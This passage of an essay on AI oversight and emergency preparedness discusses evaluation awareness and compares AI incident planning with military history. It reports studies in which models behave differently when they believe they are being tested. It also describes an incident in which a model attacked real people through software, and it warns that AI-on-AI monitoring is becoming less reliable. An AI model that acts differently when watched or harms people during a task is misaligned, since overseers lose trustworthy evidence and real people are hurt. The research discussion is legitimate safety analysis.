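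Models increasingly show evaluation awareness. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. peralice's experiment with Fable 5.2 suggests how large the effect can be. Adding a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, though it hardly changed the rate for Fable 5.1. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

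Tests can also make models look worse than they are. In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. This may be compatible with peralice's finding, since the line peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Either way, evaluators do not yet know whether to adjust a test result up or down, or by how much.

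A model can also mistake reality for an exercise. In the incident that led UK AISI to pause its testing, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through software they relied on. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, so mistaken belief doesn't fully explain its behaviour. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons as though the situation is simulated.

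Watching models in real use avoids some of these difficulties. The usual method is to have one AI system read another's actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that this method is also becoming less reliable. Armies have an easier task, since a general who visits a regiment in the field can at least recognize exhaustion.

### An emergency that may come only once

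The Prussian army bungled a mobilization in 1850, improved its methods, and used the improved methods in three wars between 1864 and 1871. An AI critical period may come only once. If companies hand most of their research to AI or make an irreversible mistake, they may have no later chance to apply what they learned.

Eisenhower's planners had the same problem, with no earlier nuclear war to learn from, but they still drew up rosters and held drills. Their work shows that a government can prepare seriously for something that has never happened. The attack never came, so their work doesn't show whether such preparations succeed.

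Jackson's paper suggests a more hopeful reply. He expects damaging AI accidents to become a regular part of life, most of them far short of a catastrophe, and thinks companies can learn from them. OpenAI did so when it improved its monitoring after the July breach. But Jackson also cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex systems with little slack, failures combine in ways that are difficult or impossible to foresee. If Perrow is right, a company may learn little about a large accident even from a long series of small ones. Many companies are not learning quickly anyway. In a Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five firms using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

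### How far to trust the military cases

The military evidence also has weaknesses, which matter more when someone applies it to another field. Königgrätz, the Marne, Normandy and Arnhem are famous because something went dramatically right or wrong. Fewer historians study campaigns in which an ordinary plan had an ordinary result.

Studying only the winners can be misleading. Suppose 80 of 100 armies plan carefully, but planning makes no difference, so half of the planners and half of the other armies win. Then 40 of the 50 winners planned carefully, and so did 40 of the 50 losers. A historian who studied only the winners would find that 80% of them had planned carefully and might well credit planning for their victories.

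Many of the accounts also come from people with reputations to protect, such as the Prussian staff after its victories, Kuhl after the Marne, and the German generals whose memoirs Boyd relied on.

Above all, the historical cases have no control group. Nobody can refight Königgrätz with a staff that never held a war game. The closest substitute is a comparison such as Prussia's mobilizations of 1850 and 1866, but the railways had improved in between. The experiments on planning methods had proper comparisons, but they mostly measured how fast teams planned and how good the plans looked.

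These weaknesses barely affect the argument about lead times, because a 12-month job does not fit into three months regardless of what happened in 1866. They matter a great deal for the claim that planning improves people's judgment after the plan fails. AI companies could test a small part of that claim. A company with 20 on-call teams could pick ten at random, drill them in stopping a training run, and a month later time all 20 in an unannounced test involving a fault that none of them had practised.
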